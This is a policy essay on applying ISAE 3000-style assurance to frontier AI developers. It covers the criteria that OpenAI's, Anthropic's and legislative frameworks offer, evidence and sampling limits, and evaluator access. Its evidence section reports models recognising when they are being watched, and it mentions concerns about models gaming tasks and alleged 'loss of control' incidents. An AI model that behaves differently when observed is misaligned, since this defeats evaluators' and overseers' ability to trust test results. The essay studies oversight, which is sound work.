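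### Can professional judgement fill the gap?

People who work in AI assurance disagree about how strictly firms should apply these tests while the field is young. In *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, Brown (2026) argues that ISAE 3000 already settles most of the questions that AI policy groups keep raising again, including independence, evidence and the form of the report. Brown founded BABL AI, which audits AI systems under ISAE 3000, so he has experience of the work and an interest in seeing more of it. His main evidence is the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled its audit rules on ISAE 3000, and firms managed to carry out the audits.

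Compact's *AI Assurance strategies for black box models* goes further and argues that the lack of clear standards should not stop auditors, because they can rely on their creativity, experience with IT audits and professional judgement. It treats criteria as a starting point to adapt to each system and its stakeholders, rather than as a checklist. In its example, a fictional lender uses an AI model to score loan applicants, and the auditor chooses fairness, reliability and security as criteria. The auditor tests fairness by comparing approval rates across groups such as men and women, and reliability by rerunning old applications to see whether the model gives the same scores.

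These are useful tests, and the second has a fairly clear answer. But suppose the first shows that the lender approves 62% of men and 55% of women. One auditor might call the difference small and another might call it discrimination. The article's fairness test doesn't include a limit that would settle the matter, so the auditor has no benchmark for judging even a careful measurement.

Practitioners also expect their clients to have a large say in the criteria. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware says the vendor first considers which risks it is trying to reduce, which later helps determine the criteria. She calls this "scope negotiation". Richard Jackson of EY says in the same article that auditors have to supplement existing frameworks, because a system that helps book a vacation can tolerate far more error than one that helps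 perform heart surgery. He is surely right that somebody has to adapt the criteria to the system.

The usual reply is that practitioners use judgement to apply criteria and cannot use it to replace them. ISAE 3000 defines professional judgement as the use of training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions about what to do in an engagement. A practitioner uses it to decide whether criteria are suitable, how many releases to examine and whether an exception is serious. If the practitioner also uses judgement as the benchmark, the opinion means only that an experienced person was satisfied. That is very close to the vague expectations and individual experiences that paragraph A46 excludes.

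This reply can be taken too far. Ordinary accounting rules also contain words such as "reasonable" and "material", and accountants could sign very little if suitable criteria had to remove all judgement. The criteria need to narrow the judgement enough for competent people to reach similar results. Accountants share a large body of guidance and past practice that narrows the meaning of "reasonable" in a set of accounts. Nothing comparable exists yet for "adequate" safeguards on a frontier model.

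Both articles that favour going ahead concede part of this. Brown writes that no one can audit the claim that "the system is fair", but that they can audit a claim about selection rates within a defined tolerance. He calls suitable criteria for technical claims "the bottleneck" and says that, in the Digital Services Act audits, each firm had to develop its own measures of what was sufficient. Two platforms could therefore behave the same way and get different results. Compact says that adaptable criteria may make audits inconsistent, and advises organisations to use recognised frameworks, define criteria for each context and be open about how they chose them.

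The harder problem is that a client who picks its own criteria can pick easy ones. Under the PCAOB text, the client or the responsible party is responsible for selecting the criteria, and one subject may have several suitable sets. In the text's example, customer satisfaction, one company might count complaints resolved to the customer's satisfaction, and another might count repeat purchases within three months. A company whose customers have no other supplier would prefer the second measure.

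An AI developer has the same freedom. It could ask for an opinion on whether an officer signed each evaluation instead of whether its safeguards withstood attacks by outsiders. If both sets of criteria are suitable, the assurance firm has no general power to insist on the harder one. The firm can object that the easier set leaves out something users need, or that the report would mislead them. These objections work best when users can speak for themselves. A bank that wants assurance on a borrower can refuse to lend until the borrower accepts stricter criteria, but members of the public cannot bargain with an AI developer this way.

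A firm that wants to rely on its judgement could try writing down what would make safeguards inadequate before it looks at the evidence. If the description is clear enough for a second team to reach similar results, the firm has drafted a possible criterion. The developer can adopt it, users can read it, and the firm can test it for the other qualities of suitable criteria. If the firm cannot write such a description, it should not give an opinion on whether the safeguards were adequate, however experienced its partners are.

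## Testing the texts that exist for AI risk governance

A firm that needs criteria will probably look first at existing documents on managing AI risk. AI developers, the California legislature, experts working with the European Commission, a US standards agency, an international standards body and the White House have all produced them. Most are meant to guide companies or commit them to something, not to give an accountant a benchmark for an opinion. The firm therefore has to identify which sentences two competent teams would apply in the same way. It also has to check which version applied during the period it examines, because some of these documents change often.

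### Frameworks that developers write for themselves

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, covers three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. Before OpenAI deploys a model that reaches High, it must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews separate reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, then makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide.

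A firm could test most of that procedure from dated records, checking whether both reports existed before deployment, whether the group reviewed them, and whether someone with the authority to decide made the decision. But it could not test whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimized the risk. Suppose the safeguards report shows that outside testers got past the model's safeguards in 3 of 100 attempts. One team might call that sufficient, while another might disagree because an attacker can try 100 times.

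OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The definition is fairly clear, but readers need to see it because an accident that killed 200 people would apparently not count as severe.

Under the framework, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided that it first confirms that the risk has really changed and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. An assurance firm can check for the public acknowledgement. It would have more trouble concluding that the exception is neutral, since OpenAI decides whether a competitor's safeguards are comparable and has a commercial reason to find that they are not.

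In Anthropic's equivalent, the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company promised until February 2026 not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept risks "below acceptable levels". "Acceptable" has the same weakness as "sufficiently". Other rules in the earlier versions were much easier to test. For example, Anthropic had to assess a model comprehensively once it was notably more capable than the last one assessed. The policy defined this as a fourfold increase in "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts improvements in algorithms. Two teams with the same training records could probably agree on whether a model had passed that threshold.

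The earlier policy also provided for an outside review, about once a year, of whether Anthropic had followed its main procedures. The company stated that the review would cover procedural compliance and not substantive outcomes. An accounting firm would probably have limited the review in the same way.

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026, and is built on Risk Reports and Frontier Safety Roadmaps. Anthropic assesses the risks from its models in the former and sets out its safety goals in the latter. A firm could check whether Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and whether the report covered the models it should have, but it would need further criteria to judge whether the analysis was sound. Goals are also weaker criteria than rules, because a company that misses a goal has not necessarily broken a promise.

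In either company's framework, a firm would probably find a list of procedures it can examine and a few central judgements it cannot.

### A true opinion on a weak framework

Compliance opinions can make a weak framework look better than a strong one. Suppose two developers each release ten models in a year. The first requires outside experts to test every model for biological weapons risk before release, but forgets to do this once. The second has no such rule and never has outside experts test anything. The first developer gets a qualified opinion and the second gets a clean one. A customer who compares only the opinions would choose the second developer, even though the first is more careful.

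The comparison could also influence what developers write. A company that expects an audit has a reason to remove ambitious rules, because each one is a possible exception in next year's report. It might improve its audit results by replacing "outside experts test every model" with "we may consult outside experts where appropriate", a weaker rule that it could hardly fail to follow.

Supporters of compliance opinions can reasonably answer that anyone can criticise the framework, because it is public, but outsiders need the opinion to know whether staff follow it. This is a good argument for readers who will read the framework, such as regulators, insurers and specialist journalists. It is less convincing for the public, most of whom will see only a headline saying that an auditor gave its approval.

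A firm can object that the second developer's criteria are incomplete without a rule on outside testing. But it has to limit which omissions it objects to, since almost any framework leaves out something that somebody would want, and a firm that objected to every omission would in effect be writing the framework.

### When the rules change during the year

Developers can change their frameworks at any time, including partway through an audit period. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's framework changed what would count as a breach. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over a competitor. The company argued, roughly, that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace.

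Suppose a firm had agreed to give an opinion on whether Anthropic followed its policy during 2026. The old rules applied for 54 days, from January 1 to February 23, and the new ones for the remaining 311. If Anthropic had kept training a model on February 10 because a competitor was close behind, even though it thought its safeguards were inadequate, the firm would have had to report a breach of a central promise. The same decision on March 10 might have complied with the new rules.

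The firm could handle the change in several ways, none of them entirely satisfactory:

- It could judge each part of the year against the rules that applied at the time. This is probably the most accurate method, but the developer needs to make a statement for each part, and readers have to understand two sets of criteria. If the company took no relevant decisions in the first 54 days, the firm would have nothing to test and could say very little about the old promise.
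- It could apply the new version to the whole year. Decisions from January might then fail because nobody had prepared a Risk Report that no rule yet required, or pass under an exception that did not yet exist.
- It could apply the old version to the whole year. Readers who relied on the pledge might want this, but the developer would have little reason to claim that it had kept a rule it had withdrawn.
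- It could examine only the period after the change. The report would be simpler, but the firm would have to ask why the client wanted to leave out the first eight weeks.

The firm should be most wary of a statement that the developer complied with its framework "as amended from time to time". A developer could truthfully say this even if it relaxed a rule on Monday and on Tuesday released a model that the old rule would have prohibited. To prevent this, the criteria could set requirements for amendments, for instance that they need board approval and a month's notice, and that the old rules still apply to any model the developer has already begun to assess. The firm could then test whether the developer met these requirements, even if it has no view on whether the change was wise.

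To decide whether a developer had a "significant lead" under the new exception, a firm would have to compare the developer's models with those of competitors, including unreleased ones. The firm has no right to inspect competitors' systems, so it would probably have to rely on public test scores. Someone would also have to define how large a lead is significant.

Anthropic did announce the change openly and published the new text, so a firm could at least establish which rules applied on which day.

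### SB 53

California's SB 53 legally requires a large frontier developer to follow its own framework for managing catastrophic risk. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A large frontier developer, broadly one with annual revenue above $500 million, must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the use of third parties, the security of unreleased models and the risks of using models inside the company.

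The statute's own requirements count as established criteria, but the developer's framework does not become established criteria just because the statute requires it. The statute prescribes which topics the framework must describe. The developer decides what to write about each one, so the firm still has to test whether the framework's content is suitable.

Some of the statutory duties are easy to check. A developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must ordinarily report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. A practitioner who has the dates and a full list of incidents can test compliance with these duties, although somebody still has to decide which changes are material. The duty to describe how the developer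 reviews the "adequacy" of its mitigations is harder to test. A practitioner can check whether the description exists, but the statute sets no standard for judging whether the mitigations are adequate.

The developer also must not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, except statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Managers who sign a statement for the auditor that the developer followed its framework all year may expose the developer to a civil penalty if they are wrong, so they have a reason to check before they sign.

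Three gaps in the law would probably matter to users. The legislature set no minimum level for thresholds or safeguards and, unlike Illinois in SB 315, did not require an independent audit. It also lets developers remove material from the published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as they describe and justify what they removed. The removed material could include the threshold that determines whether the developer may release a model.

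SB 53 also defines catastrophe very differently from OpenAI. The statute covers a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An accident that killed 200 people could therefore count under the statute but not under OpenAI's definition of severe harm. A firm that combines the two texts in one set of criteria has to choose a definition and tell readers which one.

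The document that a company publishes for SB 53 may be separate from its best-known framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for the California law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. A report that refers only to "Anthropic's safety framework" would leave readers unsure which of the two the assurance firm had examined.

### The EU Code of Practice

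Of these texts, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has the best claim to be an established criterion for frontier risk. Independent experts drafted it with support from the European Commission's AI Office and comments from hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups. They published three drafts before the final version of July 10, 2025. The Commission and the member states then accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter.

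That chapter contains ten commitments, running from writing a risk framework to reporting serious incidents. Some have precise deadlines. Signatories must give the AI Office access to a new or updated framework within five business days of confirming it. They must send an initial report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. A firm could test compliance with each deadline by comparing two dates, provided the developer's records show when it learned of the incident.

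The Code's central commitment is that a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are "acceptable". Unlike Anthropic's old policy, the Code puts some limits on how the company reaches that judgement. For each risk, the company must define "measurable" tiers in terms of what the model can do. It must include at least one tier that the model has not reached, justify how it uses the tiers, and allow a safety margin. A firm could check each of these steps. For example, if a developer defines its highest tier for cyberattacks as "very dangerous", the tier is not measurable, and both teams would probably reach that conclusion.

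However, the company still chooses the tiers and the size of the margin. Two signatories could set very different limits for the same biological weapons test, release models with the same score, and both comply. The Code also uses "appropriate" in many places. Its glossary defines the word roughly as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, which narrows the meaning only a little.

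The AI Office receives the frameworks and the detailed reports on each model, but signatories need to publish only summaries, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code is public, but each company's tiers may not be. A firm could therefore use the Code and the tiers together as criteria for a report to the AI Office or a board, but probably not for a public one.

A developer could sensibly ask for an opinion on selected duties in the Code, such as having measurable tiers and meeting the reporting deadlines. That would be more informative than an opinion on the developer's own framework, because the developer did not write the duties. It would still not settle whether the developer had complied with the AI Act, which is a legal question for the AI Office and the courts.

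### NIST and ISO/IEC 42001

NIST, the US agency that writes technical standards and guidance, published version 1.0 of its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Congress had asked for it, and the agency held workshops and invited comments on two public drafts. A good process is not enough to make criteria suitable, so a firm would also have to assess the framework itself.

NIST wrote its AI Risk Management Framework as voluntary guidance for organisations of every size and sector. The framework describes desirable outcomes under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST warns that the suggested actions are not a checklist. One outcome is that a system's "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". This does not work as a criterion because NIST does not prescribe a tolerance. Each organisation sets its own, so a developer with a very high tolerance could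 meet the requirement with a very dangerous model.

Other outcomes are easier to examine, such as having a mechanism to keep an inventory of AI systems. Even then, a firm would need to know what the inventory must contain and how complete it must be. A developer could use the framework to organise its own more precise criteria, but the framework alone would give a practitioner very little basis for signing an opinion. Compact lists it among the recognised frameworks that can make AI audits more consistent. It probably does more to make auditors cover the same topics than to make them reach the same answers.

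ISO/IEC 42001 is closer to what auditors need. *What boards should demand from AI* (Legara, 2026) describes it as the world's first standard for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to govern its AI. A joint committee of two international standards bodies published it in 2023, after national members commented and voted. Anyone can buy it, but readers of a report may not want to pay for it to understand one opinion.

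The standard contains requirements that an auditor can check fairly consistently. The organisation must assess AI risks, carry out internal audits at planned intervals, have top management review the system, and list which of the standard's reference controls it applies and justify any it omits. As Legara notes, a companion standard published in July 2025, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence and rigour expected of bodies that audit and certify these systems.

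For catastrophic risk, the standard's main weakness is that the organisation decides which parts of the business the management system covers and sets its own criteria for telling acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. A frontier developer could apply the standard to a customer service product and leave out the team that trains its most capable models. It could instead include that team, set a high limit on acceptable risk, and still meet the requirement to have a limit.

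Compact notes that ISO/IEC 42006 does not cover assurance on individual AI systems, and that nobody has yet aligned it with ISAE 3000 or SOC 2, the AICPA's framework for reports on service providers' controls. The article concludes that ISO/IEC 42001 and 42006 alone cannot provide the assurance that the AI Act requires. It also distinguishes qualitative tests of how an organisation develops and governs a system from quantitative tests of the system's behaviour, and places ISO/IEC 42001 in the qualitative group. An auditor could therefore use ISO/IEC 42001 to find that a developer has a working routine for assessing risk, but would need other criteria, and probably other experts, to judge whether a particular model is dangerous.

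An accounting firm might still use the standard's requirements as criteria in an ISAE 3000 engagement if they suit the users. The firm's report would be a different product from an ISO auditor's certificate, and the firm would do the work under a different standard.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the National Law Review, it is a one-page document that came out of a White House meeting. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise it. An assurance firm therefore cannot presume that the accord's commitments are suitable criteria.

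The signatories commit to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they act as people want) in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and will ensure that the models do not hack into technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work. An outside auditor or evaluator will independently assess whether they work. An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

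The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the commitment to have outsiders assess whether controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", and much depends on the last two words. Auditors often test something like this. For example, a company may have written down that its monitoring system must alert a named team within ten minutes whenever a model tries to reach an outside network. That written objective defines what is intended, and a practitioner can test it by checking the alert times for a sample of attempts.

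Outsiders need such a document to know what the company intended, but the company can still set a low standard in it. A detection system that its designers expected to catch a tenth of hacking attempts would be operating as intended if it caught a tenth of them. The signatories also want their technology to behave "as intended", which is much harder to test than a control, because nobody has written down everything that a general-purpose model should and should not do.

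The word "promptly" raises a smaller problem of the same kind. The companies want to identify and resolve any issues promptly, which could mean within an hour for a model that is attacking a hospital's network and within a month for a gap in the paperwork. An assurance firm could use the commitment as a criterion only after the company had set time limits for different kinds of issue.

The signatories also left most questions about the auditor open. According to the National Law Review, the Accord does not address qualifications, independence, testing methods, reporting or public disclosure, among other matters, and does not specify what the board committee must do if an auditor finds a serious problem. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord establishes neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method, and that the companies will meet regularly to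 develop standards. On the day of the signing, Trump also gave the government 60 days to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence", a term in the Accord's title that federal law did not yet define.

Some of the strongest criticism has come from people who sell audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm that offers accredited AI assurance. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), she objects that the Accord calls for independent assessments without defining who may perform them, what independence requires or how assessors should handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts and methods, and independent quality reviews, with requirements that smaller developers can afford. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network,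 2026), another commentary from the audit business, argues that a credible market also protects careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones.

Both critics have a commercial interest in rules that would keep cheaper competitors out, but the gap they describe is real. It matters most when the signatory hires an evaluator who follows no professional standard. An accounting firm already has such rules but lacks a benchmark, and better rules for auditors would not supply one. Even a fully independent and well-qualified firm would still have to ask the developer what "as intended" meant. Desai comes close to this point when she asks assessors to use defined criteria, but she does not propose any.

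Writing for EY, which also sells assurance, Smith, Link and colleagues (2026) connect the Accord with more active board oversight in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord*. A month earlier, Depa, Vanvaria and colleagues (2026) had given the firm's view in *From Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligence* that "trust must now be proven", and named independent assurance as one way to prove it. An active board committee could help with the criteria. As an intended user of the auditor's report, it could insist on written objectives for each control before hiring an auditor, and reject objectives that are too easy to meet. However, it would be acting for the board, and the public would still have no say in the criteria.

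The timetable makes this urgent. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on December 3 the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. They also agreed to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" in place by January 31, 2027, and to aim to have a board committee review compliance with the Accord by the same date.

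So the companies planned to hire their auditors up to a month before they had the standards the auditors would presumably use. An accounting firm approached in December would probably have to decline an assurance engagement on those controls until the standards existed. A developer that wants a signed opinion would do better to finish the standards first and get any help with them from a firm other than its auditor.

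Reuters also quotes the White House as saying that the auditor is "to monitor model safety". This differs from the job in the Accord, which ends when the practitioner gives a conclusion on whether controls worked during a past period. Monitoring safety is continuous and requires judging the models themselves. The firm and the developer need to agree which job they mean before signing a contract, because a board that expects continuous monitoring may be unhappy to receive a report about last quarter.

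An accounting firm could not use the federal government's own tests of models as criteria for a public opinion, however good the tests are, because outside readers could not see them. In June 2026 Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release. According to Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* (2026), the White House intends to keep the framework secret, and the process has so far run without published criteria.

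### What each text could support

The table assumes that the firm has the evidence it needs and that the developer did not change the text during the period. "Suitable" applies only to the sentences named in the middle column.

| Text | Suitable for | Unsuitable for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Whether the required reports, reviews and decisions came before deployment | Whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk; whether the thresholds are strict enough |
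| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Whether Anthropic published its Risk Reports on time and covered the right models | Whether the risk analysis is sound; whether a lead over competitors is "significant"; all of 2026 as a single period |
| California's SB 53 | Whether a framework exists, covers the ten topics and was reviewed within a year; whether notices and incident reports met their deadlines | Whether mitigations are adequate; any vague rule that the developer put into its own framework |
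| Safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice | Whether risk tiers are measurable and include one not yet reached; whether reports met their deadlines | Whether the remaining risk is "acceptable"; public reports that depend on confidential tiers |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | Organising the topics that more precise criteria should cover | An opinion on the framework as it stands, since each organisation sets its own risk tolerance |
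| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a management system with a stated scope has the required assessments, audits and reviews | Whether a particular model is safe; any part of the business outside the stated scope; whether the developer's risk limits are strict enough |
| White House Accord | Whether an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent board committee exist | Whether controls operate "as intended", until the company writes down specific objectives; whether models behave "as intended" |

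## Getting enough evidence about a frontier developer

Even if a developer replaces every vague rule in its framework with one that two competent teams would apply in the same way, a firm cannot sign an opinion until it has enough evidence that the developer kept those rules. The developer holds most of that evidence. For some questions, such as whether a safeguard makes a biological attack less likely, nobody yet knows how to produce good evidence.

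### Sufficient and appropriate evidence

Evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate, which means relevant and reliable. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3000, a practitioner is likely to need more evidence when the risk of error is higher and may need less when the evidence is better.

According to the standard, evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from outside the company, if the practitioner obtains it directly, or if someone wrote it down at the time. For release approvals, a cloud provider's record of when a model went live is better than a spreadsheet kept by the developer's staff, and a dated test log is better than an engineer's memory of the test. Internal records are more reliable when the company has good controls over them, so an approval date that any administrator can change afterwards is weak evidence.

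These rules have exceptions. A letter from a satisfied customer comes from outside the developer, but the customer probably knows nothing about the model's biological capabilities. Reliable evidence can also be irrelevant. An executive's signature on a document is excellent evidence that she signed it, but only weak evidence that she read the test results.

### The steps of a reasonable assurance engagement

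Paragraphs 46 to 66 of ISAE 3000 cover the work between planning and the conclusion. The firm starts by learning how the release process works and where the developer's statement about it could be wrong. For example, staff might have approved a model after its launch, or left a release off the list.

The firm also has to ask the developer about any actual, suspected or alleged breach of law that affects the statement. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general counted 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A firm examining OpenAI's controls for 2026 would have to consider this allegation when planning its work, even though a lawsuit alone does not prove it.

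Next, the firm evaluates the design of the controls, meaning whether they would work if everyone followed them. A rule that an officer must approve each release is poorly designed if an engineer can launch a model without the system checking for the approval. The firm must also confirm that the control exists in practice, and asking the staff is not enough. It could watch an engineer try to launch an unapproved model in a test environment and see whether the system blocks the attempt.

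The firm then tests whether the control operated throughout the period, which is generally harder than checking it on a single day. It can inspect records, observe staff, ask outsiders to confirm facts, or repeat a step itself. If it finds a late approval where it expected none, it has to revise its view of the risk and change its remaining tests.

The firm needs to test separately whether the list of releases is complete, because checking only the models on the list won't reveal any that staff left off. It can take records that the approval team does not control, such as server logs or customer invoices, and check that each model in them is on the list. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a frontier developer has many versions of its models, including research models, previews for partners, versions tuned for one customer, and internal tools with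 wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known system may miss a riskier one.

The firm must consider all the relevant evidence, including evidence against the developer's statement. Suppose the minutes of a meeting record that testing finished on May 3, but an engineer wrote on May 5 that the tests were still running. The firm has to find out which is right, and cannot prefer the minutes just because they look more official. It then has to consider whether it can trust the minutes of other meetings.

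The firm also asks senior managers for written representations that they have given it all the relevant information they know of and have evaluated the process against the criteria. A refusal to sign is also evidence. The firm should consider whether these managers are well informed, since a chief executive might sincerely confirm that no test results are missing without knowing whether that is true. The representations are necessary, but they cannot replace other evidence that the firm could reasonably expect to obtain.

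If evidence is missing, the firm first looks for another way to establish the same fact. A lost approval email does not matter much if the release system recorded the approval. If the firm finds no alternative, it might qualify its opinion over a small gap, such as test results the developer accidentally deleted for one minor release out of twelve. If the developer withheld the results for all its most capable models, the firm would probably have to disclaim an opinion or, where the law allows, withdraw.

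### What a clean sample can prove

When a control runs thousands of times a year, a firm can test a random sample. Suppose the control fails at a rate p, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that all n items in the sample pass is then (1 − p)^n. If that chance is 5% or less, a clean sample lets the firm conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p. It therefore needs the smallest n for which:

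(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

If the failure rate is 5%, the chance of seeing no failures in 58 items is 0.95^58, or about 0.051, so 58 items are just too few to bring that chance below 0.05. With 59 items, it falls to about 0.048.

| Failure rate to rule out | Items needed, with no failures found |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.03% | 9,985 |

A firm that wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a failure rate of 5% has to plan for 93 items instead of 59.

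Sampling suits routine controls. If staff made 4,000 requests in a year for access to model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a model, an assurance firm could test 59 of them. But even if it found no improper approvals in that sample, there could still be nearly 200 among the 4,000, and a single one could be enough for someone to steal the weights.

Major release decisions are too few for sampling to help. Suppose a developer made twelve in a year and one of them lacked the required approval. A firm that examined six at random would miss it half the time, and a firm that examined eleven would still miss it about 8% of the time. To be at least 95% sure of catching it, the firm has to examine all twelve. It then no longer needs a sampling formula, but it has little basis for predicting whether the next release will have the required approval.

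Tests of the model itself can produce much larger samples. Suppose testers send a model 10,000 dangerous requests and it refuses every one. The firm can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If users send a million similar requests, nearly 300 dangerous answers would be consistent with that result. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need about three million tests without a failure.

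The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. If the testers wrote 50 basic requests and reworded each one 200 times, the 10,000 results might provide little more evidence than 50 independent tests. Fifty such tests with no failures would only rule out a failure rate above about 6%.

The limit applies only to the conditions the testers sampled. If they wrote every request in English and gave the model no internet access, the result doesn't cover Korean requests or a model that can browse. Attackers also choose their requests deliberately rather than at random. They can keep trying until one works, then reuse it.

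### Whether the process ran and whether it reduced risk

Dated records can show that staff tested a model and that an executive then approved it. They are much weaker evidence that this process reduced the risk, because the reduction depends on what the test measured. If the assurance firm repeated the developer's test and got the same score, it would know that the developer had reported the score correctly, but not whether a low score means the model is safe.

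People who evaluate models are fairly open about this problem. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, explains that it is difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, an evaluation researcher at Stanford, finds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, worries that models increasingly recognise when they are being watched, which makes it hard to learn how they behave unobserved.

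Evaluators also have too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

An accounting firm could still reasonably use the test results as part of its evidence. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that evaluation results are among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. The difficulty comes when a conclusion about risk depends almost entirely on test results.

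Accountants already deal with clients who prepare for the audit. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners take care when discussing the timing of detailed procedures with a client, because the tests could become too predictable. A model is harder to surprise than a client. Maurice Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not detect that they are looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that sampling random interactions does not let anyone anticipate new problems. He added that some older models' written reasoning showed that they had recognised the person they were dealing with, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

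Auditors often give opinions on uncertain things, such as the value of a bank's loans. A bank eventually learns which borrowers repaid, so its auditor can compare old estimates with what happened. But developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a year without one adds almost no evidence. By the formula above, it only rules out an annual probability above 95%. Three such years would rule out an annual probability above about 63%, if the risk stayed constant.

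A firm can therefore probably find enough evidence for the statement "we ran the tests our rules require and did not release any model that failed them", but probably not for "our safeguards kept the risk of catastrophe acceptably low", even if somebody defines "acceptably".

### Access to confidential records

Even evidence about the process depends on what the developer lets the firm see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore gives outside evaluators access to the information and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions.

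Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is the most extensive so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. The exclusion of privileged information could hinder an accounting firm with similar access. If a company's lawyers wrote the memo that persuaded its executives to release a model, the firm might never learn why they approved it.

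OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced the company's own pilot with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro reports that, depending on the evaluation, the assessors may see source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documentation, and talk to the researchers responsible. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) describes significant limits. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection", and it selects the staff Apollo may interview. Transluce has access only to models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

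The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so readers might discount its tone, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, though he welcomes the choice of partners and OpenAI's decision to run it voluntarily.

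These evaluators are not giving opinions under ISAE 3000. An accounting firm that accepted the same terms would have a serious problem, because ISAE 3000 treats restrictions by the responsible party as a possible scope limitation. The firm could still sign if it found enough evidence elsewhere. For a narrow opinion on approvals, it might not need to see any trade secrets. But it would need to choose whom to interview, since a developer that picks the interviewees can leave out the engineer who objected to a release. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors primarily need access to people, and that a million documents can be as useless to them as none.

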